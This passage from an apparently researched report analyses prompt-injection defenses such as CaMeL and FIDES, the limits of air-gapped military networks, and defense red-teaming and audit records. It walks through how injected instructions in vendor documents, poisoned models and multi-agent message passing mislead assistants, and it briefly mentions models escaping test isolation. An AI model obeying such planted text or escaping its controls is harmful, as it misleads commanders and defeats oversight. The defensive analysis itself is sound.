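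Hostile text can still affect the values the program uses. The quarantined model might report a false price, which would send the order to the wrong vendor. If the program contains a choice, such as ordering elsewhere when a vendor is out of stock, the text can also influence which option it takes. The rules in the last step can limit the damage if someone has thought to include the right ones.

### How much CaMeL prevents, and what it costs

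Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with no rules in the last step, so their results measure the protection from the fixed plan alone. In their version of AgentDojo, a coordinating agent divides each task among specialist agents. The average attack success rate across five models fell from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. GPT-4.1 had the largest drop, from 36.1 to 0.5 percent.

All the remaining successful attacks involved one agent passing text to another. The receiving agent treated the whole message as its user's request, including any parts that had come from outside. The brigade could have this problem when its assistant exchanges messages with the maintenance shop's agent, even if CaMeL protects both. The researchers solved this by sending instructions and data between agents separately, so that the second agent's planning model receives only the instructions. With this change, none of the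 attacks worked on any of the five models.

Models complete fewer tasks under CaMeL's protection. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance problems, the share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average. It fell by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, and sending data separately lowered it by less than one further point. If the brigade's assistant used to complete 80 orders in 100, a loss of 13.4 points would mean it completed about 67, and the clerk would have to do the 13 it no longer completed by hand. The strongest models also lost less than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the AgentDojo tasks, so the loss may shrink as models get better at planning.

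Most of the failures occurred because the planning model had to fix its plan before seeing any data. Suppose a vendor writes that a filter has a new part number. An ordinary assistant would look up the new number, but a CaMeL assistant can do so only if its program allowed for that possibility. In some tests, a specialist agent could not find the requested data and returned data for a different machine or period, and the program continued without detecting the error. A similar error might leave the brigade with an order based on last month's stock.

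A request to "deal with the maintenance shop's emails" is harder still, because the emails determine what the assistant should do. A plan written before anyone reads them can cover only requests that the planner predicted.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a similar difficulty, since they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out in advance what to do in each situation it might meet. The resulting programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for AgentDojo tasks. Frontier models kept at most 57 percent of their normal performance. A misleading screen could still steer the agent into the wrong branch, and the available checks are not guaranteed to prevent this.

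*ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also significantly slower than filters and prompt-based defenses, since its planning model has to write a whole program where an ordinary agent writes a short tool request. Computing cost is a smaller concern. Running the 629 AgentDojo security cases on GPT-4o in 2024 cost about $35, or less than six cents each, so even several times as many model calls would add little to the price of an order. Staff time probably costs more, because someone has to document every tool's output and write and maintain the rules.

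### Labels instead of a fixed plan

A system can also let the model plan as it goes and check each action against labels on the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft. One label records whether a piece of data is trusted, and another records who may read it. A result that draws on several pieces of data is untrusted if any piece is untrusted, and only people who may read every piece may read the result.

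Suppose the clerk and the supply officer may read the stock list, while the clerk and a vendor may read the vendor's email. For a reply that draws on both:

{clerk, supply officer} ∩ {clerk, vendor} = {clerk}

The software therefore won't send that reply to the vendor unless a person approves it. This safeguard works whether the assistant followed a hostile instruction or misunderstood the clerk.

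FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable rules, but some attacks succeeded when the rules were switched off. FIDES also hides untrusted text from the main model where it can, which reduced task completion by 6.3 percent compared with a basic agent when neither had rules. When both had rules, FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks than the basic agent using GPT-4o and 16 percent more using OpenAI's o1, probably because the basic agent reads untrusted text directly and the rules then block many of its later actions.

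*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports a further gain from giving the planner the rules. The planner can then choose steps the rules allow, so it completes more tasks and asks for human approval less often.

Microsoft has begun to put these ideas into products. In May 2026 it added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), if a developer forgets to label a tool's output, the software treats it as trusted and public. If a brigade forgot to label the output of its parts catalog, the software would therefore trust everything vendors wrote there. Distrusting unlabeled data by default would be safer, and Microsoft has asked users whether they would accept that.

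Labels can also spread too far. If the main model reads one vendor's email, everything it does for the rest of that session counts as untrusted, and the clerk may have to approve every order. To avoid this, FIDES by default keeps the email away from the main model and has a quarantined model summarize it. This requires a second model call, and the main model has to work from the summary.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental support for this technique in GitHub's command-line coding agent and its MCP server. The server labels text from public repositories as untrusted and text from private ones as private and trusted. A rule against posting private data publicly after reading untrusted text would have blocked the leak between repositories described earlier. But trusting everything in a private repository is risky, because hostile text can get in there too.

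Blocked actions are also useful warnings. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. If the supply assistant suddenly tries to email its stock list, someone should find out what it had just read.

### Can anyone fully mitigate prompt injection?

The guarantees of CaMeL and FIDES are compatible with David C's view that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, because his doubts concern the language model itself. CaMeL doesn't need a model that always resists injection, since its designers assume the quarantined model will sometimes be misled and therefore give it no tools. David C recommends the CaMeL paper, along with safeguards in ordinary software that work the same way every time. He also warns buyers about any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

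Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also consider it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, but they think agents with narrower jobs can. The brigade could have a guarantee that no vendor's email will change a delivery address, because software can check where the address came from, but not that the assistant will choose the best vendor, because that depends on whether the vendors' emails are true.

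Even the narrower guarantee assumes that the software has no bugs and that the planning model and tool descriptions are trustworthy. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Garby's team found a flaw in CaMeL's interpreter, which can treat a value as trusted even though untrusted data influenced it indirectly. CaMeL also would not protect the brigade from a backdoor in its planning model, and a hostile supplier could still try to mislead that model through a tool's description. Units that use these designs therefore still need to vet their models and pin their tools.

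People may also weaken the rules to get work done. A supply officer who is tired of approval requests might mark all email from regular vendors as trusted. An attacker who took over one of those vendors' accounts could then get back in. Garby advises reviewers to look closely wherever a system relaxes its own guarantee to stay usable.

*The Devil is in the Context* shows how hard it can be to choose a defense. CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5 percent, but completed only 27.5 percent of tasks, while the better filter let through 7.5 percent of attacks and completed 90 percent of tasks. A model trained to resist injection had an attack success rate of 17.5 percent, no better than the undefended model. These percentages are all consistent with a set of just 40 cases, in which CaMeL would have let through one attack and the filter three. If so, the difference in security could easily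 be chance, but the difference in completed tasks is too large to be.

Many offices would choose the filter on these figures, but its result applies only to the attacks in that test, and a determined attacker will look for others. CaMeL's restriction on new actions does not depend on recognizing the attack. The brigade could reasonably use a filter and a resistant model for summaries, and keep the stricter design for orders and outgoing messages. Microsoft similarly considers ordinary tool use adequate when the worst possible result is a wrong answer. A military unit should be slower to accept that, because a commander may act on that wrong answer.

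## Does a classified or isolated network keep these attacks out?

Armed forces have long kept secret material on separate networks. This blocks most outsiders and makes it hard to get stolen data out. But people still have to bring in documents, software and models to do their work, and an attacker can try to use any of them.

### How isolation works

A security domain is a network under one owner and one security policy. Adam (2024), in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Pentagon briefing, gives NIPRNet, SIPRNet and JWICS as American examples. NIPRNet carries unclassified material, SIPRNet carries secret material, and JWICS carries top secret material. Users need a security clearance for SIPRNet and JWICS, and Harper reported that the Pentagon plans to put frontier models on both.

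An air gap physically separates a network from less trusted ones. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), data can cross an air gap only on removable media, such as a disc, or through a cross-domain solution. A cross-domain solution is a transfer system that blocks everything by default, inspects what people submit and passes on only what its rules allow. The directorate points out that hand-carrying a disc also bridges the gap, often with fewer checks than a cross-domain solution applies.

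The Australian Signals Directorate's current rules, in *Gateways* (2026), require a transfer system between a secret or top-secret network and any network in another domain. Data entering the more secret network and data leaving it must take separate paths with separate checks. One-way connections use data diodes, devices that pass data in one direction only, so an intruder can't take data out by the path that brought the attack in. A US National Security Agency policy (NSA, 2019) applies a similar idea to removable media on the agency's own systems. Staff may use a thumb drive for only one transfer between classification levels, so they can't reuse it to carry something back.

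According to Adam, the most widely deployed kind of cross-domain solution is an access system. It lets someone on a secret network work on a less secret one by sending keystrokes down and screen images up, without moving any files. A clerk can still read a false figure on that screen and type it into a secret report. A model that reads screens would also take in any text in those images.

GenAI.mil, which runs at Impact Level 5 and launched with a link to Google Search, is not isolated in this sense.

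### What transfer systems inspect

Suppose the brigade moves its supply-planning assistant to a secret network because its orders would reveal the date of an exercise. Vendors can no longer email it, so a clerk collects their price lists on the unclassified network each week and submits them for transfer. One list contains an instruction to the model and a false delivery date. The table applies the main checks in GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025), part of the New Zealand government's security manual.

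| Check | What it looks for | Likely result for this price list |
|---|---|---|
| File type and format | A permitted, properly built file | Passes |
| Antivirus scan | Malicious code | Finds none |
| Metadata check | Hidden properties, such as the author's name | Removes them and leaves the text |
| Data range check | Values outside set limits | Passes a plausible date |
| Keyword search | Signs of classified or inappropriate material | Finds none |
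| Protective marking check | A permitted classification label | Passes, since the list is unclassified |
| Manual inspection | Suspicious content that software missed | Depends on the reviewer |

Only the reviewer has much chance of stopping this list. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and that they get worse as the material gets longer or arrives more often. Its warning is about reviewers who check data for leaks, but reviewers of incoming price lists face the same difficulty.

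Transfer systems can also clean files. Agencies have invested in filters that strip malware out of a document or email before it enters the network, according to Federal News Network's *Defense, intel agencies look to “raise the bar” on cybersecurity*. The Australian directorate recommends converting files into another format, which changes the binary content but keeps the result "semantically equivalent" to the original. This works well against malware, which depends on exact bytes, but it deliberately preserves the meaning of the words, which is what an injected instruction depends on. Turning a PDF into plain text might help a reviewer by exposing words that were invisible on the page, but the model would read them either way.

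Fixed formats protect much better. The US standards agency NIST has a control, reproduced by Open Security Architecture, for filters that require "fully enumerated formats". If a price message can contain only a part number, a price and a delivery date, each limited to certain characters, nobody can use it to send the model written instructions, though a false date can still get through. Intelligence reports can't use such a narrow format, because much of their value is in the free text.

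None of these documents describes a check for whether a text is true or contains an instruction for a model. Another NIST control uses filters to look for "unsanctioned information", which each organization defines for itself. An organization could include injected instructions in its definition, but it would then need a detector and staff to handle false alarms. The inspection guides on NSA's public list date from 2012 to 2018 and cover formats such as JPEG images, email and biometric records. One related study is about finding security markings in images.

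Public documents don't describe what the newest American filters do. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* describes the office that sets standards for cross domain systems, including their filtering. Adam notes that the office updates its security requirements every year, but it keeps them on a site that requires government credentials. Newer systems may screen for injected instructions, but the public documents give no evidence of it.

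The vendor Owl Cyber Defense advertises in *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Data* that its transfer systems protect AI from data poisoning and manipulation by letting only "validated" data through. Accepting data only from approved sources and in approved formats reduces those risks, but it can't verify that a well-written report is true.

### The four threats on a secret network

| Threat | What the secret network blocks | What it leaves open |
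|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Emails from outsiders and pages from the live web | Instructions in documents that staff bring in |
| Data poisoning | Most attempts to send a trigger from outside | A backdoor already in the model |
| Retrieval manipulation | Direct access to the document store for outsiders | False reports that staff import, and changes by insiders |
| Excessive agency | Actions on outside systems and most routes for sending data out | Harmful orders and changes inside the network |

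Isolation can greatly reduce the risk of prompt injection. Suppose outsiders send 1,000 hostile emails to an assistant on an unclassified network, each with an independent 0.5 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 99 percent. If only 30 hostile documents reach the same assistant on a secret network, that chance falls to about 14 percent, even though the model is just as easy to mislead. The senders also don't find out whether an attempt worked, so they can't easily improve the next one.

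Isolation protects least against a poisoned model, because the unit brings in the backdoor itself. DoD's (2025) guide to AI cybersecurity lists poisoned datasets and compromised commercial products among the threats in acquiring AI. The Pentagon already runs commercial models on its classified systems, and it changes suppliers. Michael told reporters that the move from Anthropic's models to other suppliers' was about 90 percent complete by September 10 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Using several suppliers makes the military less dependent on any one of them, but each new model adds parameters that a format check can't show to be safe. A classified network makes it harder to deliver a rare trigger phrase, but it doesn't protect in this way against the triggers that worked best in Hu and colleagues' tests, which were ordinary text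 of a kind already in the victim's files.

Intelligence analysts on isolated networks still use web material, which they collect elsewhere and bring in. Carter (2026) reports in *CIA hit by breach of open-source intelligence systems* that in November 2026 a breach hit an unclassified network that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to gather open-source intelligence. The breach did not lead to a classified leak, and a person quoted by DiMolfetta (2026) in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* also said that classified systems were unaffected.

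Separation therefore seems to have worked against theft. But an intruder who altered material on such a network might not need to break into a classified one, because an analyst could transfer the false report there. The breach alone is not evidence that anyone did this. Readers may also trust a report more once it is on a secret network, even though the transfer system mainly checked that the file was safe to open.

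Moving an assistant to a classified network changes only which systems its excessive permissions reach. If it can alter maintenance records on the unclassified network, the same permission lets it alter them on the secret one. It still needs a path down to the unclassified network, because its orders have to reach commercial vendors. The Australian directorate considers it unlikely that a transfer system handling complex files can eliminate leaks entirely, since there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data inside other data. The system can only reduce how much gets out. An order form with a few fixed fields leaves far less room for hidden data than a letter does.

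An attacker who only wants to mislead the brigade doesn't need to get data out of the network. If the assistant postpones an order because of the false delivery date, the generators may fail during the exercise.

Insiders can bypass the transfer system by writing directly to the document store. Clearances reduce the number of hostile insiders but not the number of honest mistakes. The Australian directorate also counts "deceived" insiders as a threat, which would include the clerk who submits the hostile price list. Isolation can also fail by accident, as when a configuration mistake in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests connected supposedly isolated models to the internet.

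### Risks that arise inside

A clearance sets the highest level of material that a person may see, and under the need-to-know rule the person may see only the documents within that limit that their job requires. Everyone on the brigade's secret network has a secret clearance, so a search that checked only clearances would show a supply clerk the intelligence section's reports. The search has to enforce each document's permissions, just as it would on an unclassified network.

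Those permissions don't cover what a model can reveal by combining documents. Suppose the clerk may read the filter stock, the maintenance schedule and the date of the exercise. Together they show that half the brigade's generators will be out of service in the second week, a fact that may deserve a higher classification than any of the three documents. Nobody had written that fact down, so it has no access list. People could always work out such things, but a model can do it in seconds for anyone who asks. A store of 1,000 documents contains 499,500 pairs, far too many for security officers to review in advance.

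DoD advises planners to consider this risk and to involve data owners and the officials who decide classifications. It refers them to existing manuals and says its guide "does not delve into classification differences", except to require that the most restricted intelligence systems follow existing policies. There appears to be no public information on how the Pentagon's classified deployments enforce need-to-know in search or mark an answer drawn from several documents.

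Reader labels like those in FIDES would keep a restricted document's contents from the wrong reader, but they would miss the generator example, where the combined information is more sensitive than its parts. Ordinary software, rather than the model, should also assign each answer's classification marking, because a misled model might mark a secret summary as unclassified and a marking check at the transfer point would accept that label. A keyword search might catch the mistake, but the Australian Signals Directorate warns that such searches alone won't stop deliberate leaks.

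A search index that holds documents with many different labels resembles a multilevel system. The directorate considers such systems very difficult to assure, and Australia had no authorized ones when the directorate last updated its guidance in 2021. The brigade could avoid some of the difficulty by building a separate index for each group of users, but each group's assistant would then find fewer documents.

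Isolation also slows repairs, because a model on an isolated network stays the same until someone brings in an update. GCSB requires agencies to block executable files from entering secret networks, so a software update needs an approved exception or another route. The caution is sensible, since the Australian directorate warns that routine patching can compromise an air-gapped network.

But delayed model updates leave known weaknesses in place. In OpenAI's automated test of indirect injection, attacks succeeded about 18 times as often against the older GPT-5.6 Sol as against GPT-6 Astra, so a network still running Sol would be at higher risk. The Pentagon does not appear to have published how long model updates take to reach its classified networks.

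Conventional software on those networks may also be weak, so an intruder or a misled agent already inside might meet little resistance. In June 2026, a US official said that an Anthropic model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems during testing, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, citing NSA head General Joshua Rudd, told a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The NSA declined to comment. Warner's remark does not specify what access the model had at the start, and it concerns break-ins rather than prompt injection.

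### Is isolation enough for now?

EchoLeak, the best-documented injection flaw in an office assistant, needed an email from outside and a way to send data back. A secret network blocks outside email and removes most ways to send data out. An attacker would have to guess which document a clerk will copy onto the network and write it for a system they can't test, and would learn little from failure. Everyone on the network has a clearance and an account in their own name. Stricter designs such as CaMeL also make an assistant complete fewer tasks, so a unit might reasonably keep a more useful assistant and rely on the network for protection. This is a sound choice if the assistant only summarizes documents written inside the network and its users check the sources.

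F5's *IL5/6 won’t save you* (2025) argues that a protected network and read-only access do not guarantee safety. F5 sells security products, and it discusses Levels 5 and 6 together although only Level 6 is for classified material. But its warning is sound, because even a read-only assistant can give a commander a false answer. The lack of publicly known attacks on models in classified networks is weak evidence of safety, since governments would probably classify any that occurred. Foreign intelligence services also have the resources to plant many documents and wait.

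A unit has less reason to rely on isolation as it brings in more material and gives its agents more power. If 300 hostile documents reached the secret network instead of 30, the 14 percent chance in the earlier example would rise to about 78 percent. The brigade should not loosen the assistant's permissions just because the network is secret. It could import prices in fixed fields, keep other outside documents in a separate collection, and have a person approve any order that depends on them.

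## What have tests and incidents shown about defense systems?

Most of the published evidence on these attacks comes from civilian products and laboratory experiments, and armed forces have released very little about their own systems. The American record consists mainly of one red-teaming exercise with a published count of findings, an early-stage research program, brief descriptions of security testing, and an internal Army memo about weaknesses mostly unrelated to AI.

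### The red-teaming pilot in military medicine

In fall 2024 the Pentagon's AI office had more than 200 people look for faults in three popular language models through red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it with permission. The testers were volunteers from the workforce instead of a small team of security specialists. According to the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025), the volunteers included clinicians and health care analysts from the agency, the military's medical university and the armed services.

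The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the exercise, which covered two possible uses: summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot. The volunteers made up patients to protect real patients' privacy. In January 2025 officials announced more than 800 findings of "potential vulnerabilities and biases", according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* (2025). A spokesperson said that some of these involved demographic bias but gave few other details. Even without an attacker, a chatbot with such a bias might give two patients with the same symptoms different advice because of their age or sex.

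The 800 findings are hard to interpret because officials did not publish the number of attempts. If 200 volunteers had each tried 20 prompts, the rate would be 20 percent of attempts. If each had tried 200, it would be 2 percent. Several volunteers may also have reported the same fault. Officials did not say how many findings, if any, involved injected instructions.

The organizers hid the models' names during the exercise to prevent bias, and the Pentagon did not release the names afterward. A military hospital therefore can't use the results to choose between products, and the companies have probably replaced all three models since.

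The Pentagon planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors, and to write a playbook so that other parts of the department could run similar exercises. The datasets could be useful for detecting dangerous medical advice, which clinicians are well placed to notice. They may be less useful against attackers, because attackers can adapt to any fixed test and few clinicians have experience planting hostile text. An earlier exercise in spring 2024 offered participants money, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. A reward may attract people more skilled at attacking.

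### SABER

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) runs a program called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) to find out how well attacks on AI work in the field. Researchers had mostly demonstrated such attacks in laboratories, where they control the data completely, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). An attacker who paints a pattern on a truck to fool a drone has to cope with dust, distance and bad light, so success rates in the laboratory may be higher than those in the field.

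DARPA's *SABER* notes that much of the earlier work on robustness dealt with natural changes. For example, a vehicle that learned to drive in a forest might have to cross a desert. An enemy, by contrast, looks for the conditions in which the system does worst. When DARPA announced the SABER program, no group was known to test deployed military AI for such weaknesses under operational conditions, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers eye project to assess vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence*.

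SABER is meant to create one. According to AFCEA, the program begins with four months of planning, followed by a nine-month stage with four exercises. In those exercises, organizers set baseline measures for the attacking red team and the defending blue team. They also test unmanned ground vehicles repeatedly to make the red team more effective. The defense company BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests.

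DARPA does not appear to have published any results yet. If the 13 months began with these awards, the first set of exercises would not end until the spring or summer of 2027.

The results may also be of little use for judging language-model assistants. DARPA asked for tools to assess battlefield systems, "including both ground and air autonomy", so the main subjects are probably vehicles and aircraft that depend on sensors. The brigade's supply-planning assistant has different weaknesses, but a unit that uses such an assistant could borrow the method of having a red team attack the real system in realistic conditions while its defenders try to stop the attack.

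### Testing before ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil

Work on a version of ChatGPT for controlled unclassified information on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil began in February 2026. In June an OpenAI official expected it to launch in early July, but it launched on August 31, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The article does not say whether security testing caused the delay.

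A former defense official who had taken part in such tests told Nextgov that the process was "arduous". The department has to find computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, builds the environment, and the NSA looks for ways an attacker might get in or the model might get out.

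Both questions are about the boundary around the system, which an injected instruction can cross in a file that a clerk uploads. The official's description doesn't mention testing for injected instructions, though the NSA may well do that too, since it has published guidance on similar attacks.

In its announcement, the Department of War stated that the product is accredited at Impact Level 5 but did not describe any tests. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) mentions safeguards in the model and the platform, and promises that the military's data will stay in the government environment and won't be used to train the company's public models. That promise should reassure the service members who worried about where their questions were going. But neither organization has published which attacks the testers tried, how often those attacks succeeded, or what had to change before the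 launch.

Navy guidance forbids putting personal or health information into GenAI.mil, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). If staff obey, a successful attack can't expose those records, but it could still affect important work. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the platform to write a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks with nine writers, a task that had traditionally taken a much larger staff six to nine months. If a planted document put an error into the draft, fewer people would have less time to catch it.

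### The dispute over independent assessment

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, argues that the Pentagon has not assessed commercial models properly. She was responding to the contracts, worth up to $200 million each, that the Pentagon awarded to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in the summer of 2025. She told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than these awards did. She also pointed out that the department had recently halved its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether military systems work in realistic conditions.

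Khlaaf accepts that some experimental projects don't need such assessments, but she thinks the published results for these models suggest they would probably fail the usual standards for systems that support critical military work. An independent assessor should verify the company's claims and check that nobody has compromised any part of the system's development.

The speed of the awards is weak evidence, because the Pentagon can sign a contract and test the product afterward, as it did with ChatGPT. Her point about the test office is stronger, since a smaller office can do less testing at any stage.

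Khlaaf also cited an episode in which xAI's Grok praised Hitler after the company changed the model's standing instructions. Longer testing before release would not have caught that change, so the episode is a reason to test after every update.

She considers commercial models a much greater security threat than models built for military use, which is plausible given how exposed commercial models' training data is. But military projects have security problems too. SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* reports that about 700,000 people across the Pentagon had used NIPRGPT, a chatbot built for the military, before the Army blocked it in April 2025 over concerns about "cybersecurity and data governance".

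The Pentagon does not appear to have replied to Khlaaf publicly. Its general position, according to CDAO, is that certification at Impact Level 5 makes the tools on GenAI.mil "secure for operational use". This doesn't answer her criticism, because a cloud service can protect its data well while running a model that follows instructions in a hostile document. The NSA's role in testing is a better answer, because the agency doesn't sell the models. But the NSA is part of the Pentagon and hasn't published its results, so outsiders can't tell whether the testing was good enough.

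### The Army's memo on its battlefield network

The most detailed public criticism of a defense system's security is about Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), an Army platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders and hosts many applications, including AI services. The defense company Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others, and said that eight weeks after the award it had a version working in a battlefield test.

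On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, signed an internal memo that called for treating the NGC2 prototype as "very high risk". According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), the memo said that any authorized user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need. The system kept no log of what users did, and it ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws still awaiting review. According to Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Chiulli saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system".

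These are ordinary security failures that can occur in software without a language model. But they would make an attack on a language model worse, as the table shows.

| Weakness in the memo | Ordinary harm | Added harm if an AI assistant uses the system |
|---|---|---|
| Every user can open everything | An insider reads secret files | A misled assistant can fetch any file for anyone |
| No log of users' actions | Nobody can trace a leak | Nobody can find the document that misled the assistant |
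| Unassessed outside applications | An intruder gets in through a coding flaw | A compromised application sends the assistant hostile text |

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, replied that the review had helped the Army sort through the vulnerabilities quickly and "put mitigations in place" (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*). His claim is more modest than the article's headline, since a mitigation may reduce a risk without removing it. Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot". Palantir stated that reviewers had found no vulnerabilities in its own platform, which does not establish whether the other companies' applications had any.

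The Army can reasonably argue that an early prototype is likely to have faults and that a review is supposed to find them before soldiers depend on the system. But neither the Army nor the companies published evidence that would let an outsider check the repairs.

By August 2026 the platform had grown to more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). The Army official in charge of modernizing command and control said every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the system. Army Cyber Command had also assessed the platform's defenses over the previous year. These checks address the problem of unassessed applications described in the memo. But code scans would not detect a hostile instruction in a document, because the document isn't code.

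During recent testing, monitoring software detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. Axios does not report what they found, so the application may have been under attack or merely faulty, and nothing suggests that AI was involved. The monitoring is still an improvement on a prototype that kept no record of its users' actions.

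### What auditors have examined

Government auditors have looked at NGC2 and other military AI, but their public findings include almost nothing about the attacks described here. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the Army's battlefield networks from January 2025 to August 2026. The only two recommendations in GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) are that the Army draw up a detailed schedule for equipping its units and estimate the total cost.

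Congress had asked for a review of the Army's approach and plans, so the lack of security recommendations doesn't mean the auditors found the system secure. The report notes that after an exercise in January and February 2026, the Army's test command listed a review of "system vulnerabilities" among the subjects for future tests. Some of that work was therefore still to be done several months after Garciga's reply to the memo.

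The Pentagon's inspector general has examined Maven, the system that US forces used to help strike targets in Iran. The February 2026 evaluation covered Maven's integration by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery. The report, *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* (DoD OIG, 2026), is classified, and no redacted version is available. Its one recommendation is still open and also classified, so the public can't tell whether it concerns security.

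In June 2026 the Department of War's inspector general began checking whether officials had acted on earlier recommendations about AI. The memo announcing the review, *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), lists five earlier reports and contains no findings of its own. Two of the reports are classified, including the one on Maven, and two others are about quantum technologies. The fifth is a 2024 evaluation of how the Pentagon's AI office governs and buys AI.

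Outsiders also lack a full list of the systems auditors might examine. Other federal agencies submit inventories of how they use AI, but GAO notes that the Defense Department is exempt.

### Why a lack of reported attacks is weak evidence

None of these tests, audits and press reports describes a confirmed prompt injection, poisoned model, manipulated search or hijacked agent in a military system in use. *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, a September 2026 Foreign Policy In Focus article critical of GenAI.mil's expansion, acknowledged that the expansion had not yet led to a catastrophic breach. It predicted that the danger would grow as staff became comfortable with the tools and less careful about what they shared.

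A successful attack becomes public only if someone notices the harm, recognizes the cause and reveals it, and each step can easily fail. If a planted stock list makes the brigade's assistant report 140 filters instead of 12, the clerk may blame a bad model or an old spreadsheet. Even a trained investigator would struggle to find the cause on a system that kept no logs, such as the early NGC2 prototype. Users also may not know what normal behavior looks like. DefenseScoop reported that when the launch message for GenAI.mil appeared on their screens, staff in one Army office wondered whether someone had hacked their computers.

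The last step, disclosure, is the least likely. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to disclose the escapes from their own tests, but a military that did the same would tell an enemy which attack had worked. The Pentagon has been reluctant to discuss even routine matters. DefenseScoop reported that it was "broadly unforthcoming" about how it was resolving concerns over GenAI.mil.

A rough calculation shows how little silence proves. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that someone notices a given attack, a 50 percent chance that they then recognize it as an attack on the AI, and a 10 percent chance that they make it public. The chance that the public hears of it is

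0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.015, or 1.5 percent.

If ten such attacks had succeeded, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.985¹⁰, or about 86 percent. Someone who initially thought ten successful attacks and none were equally likely should therefore lower the chance of ten only from 50 percent to about 46 percent after hearing of none. These inputs are guesses, but as long as successful attacks are rarely made public, a lack of reports is only weak evidence that none occurred.

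The lack of public reports is stronger evidence against attacks that do obvious damage. If an agent deleted a large base's personnel records, thousands of people would notice, and some would probably talk to reporters. If the three steps have chances of 90, 90 and 50 percent, the public would hear of about 40 percent of such attacks, and the chance that ten would all stay secret is under 1 percent. There have therefore probably not been many attacks of this kind. An enemy who wanted to keep using an assistant would avoid such damage and would do better to change a few figures that nobody checks.

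There may also have been few attacks so far. GenAI.mil opened only in December 2025, and its users could not build agents until March 2026. Attackers who can get in with a stolen password or through an unpatched server may see no reason to try newer methods.

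## What do law and official guidance require?

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to write security rules for its AI systems, but most of the detailed guidance so far is advisory. A supply officer who sets up an agent can choose not to follow a recommendation but must follow department-wide policies and contract terms.

### What Congress ordered in the 2026 act

Congress sets defense policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act. The act for fiscal 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. Its main provisions on AI security are Sections 1512, 1513 and 1533.

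Section 1512 gave the secretary of defense 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to put a cybersecurity policy for AI into effect across the department. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), as published in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, requires the policy to address "adversarial prompt injection", jailbreaks, data leakage, model tampering and supply-chain attacks. The policy must also address model extraction, in which someone copies a model by studying its answers, and serialization attacks, which hide malicious code in a saved model file. It must set testing and monitoring standards and staff training requirements. The secretary also had to report to the two armed services committees by August 31, 2026, on how well existing practices work. The report must cover both approved AI products and AI software that staff use without authorization.

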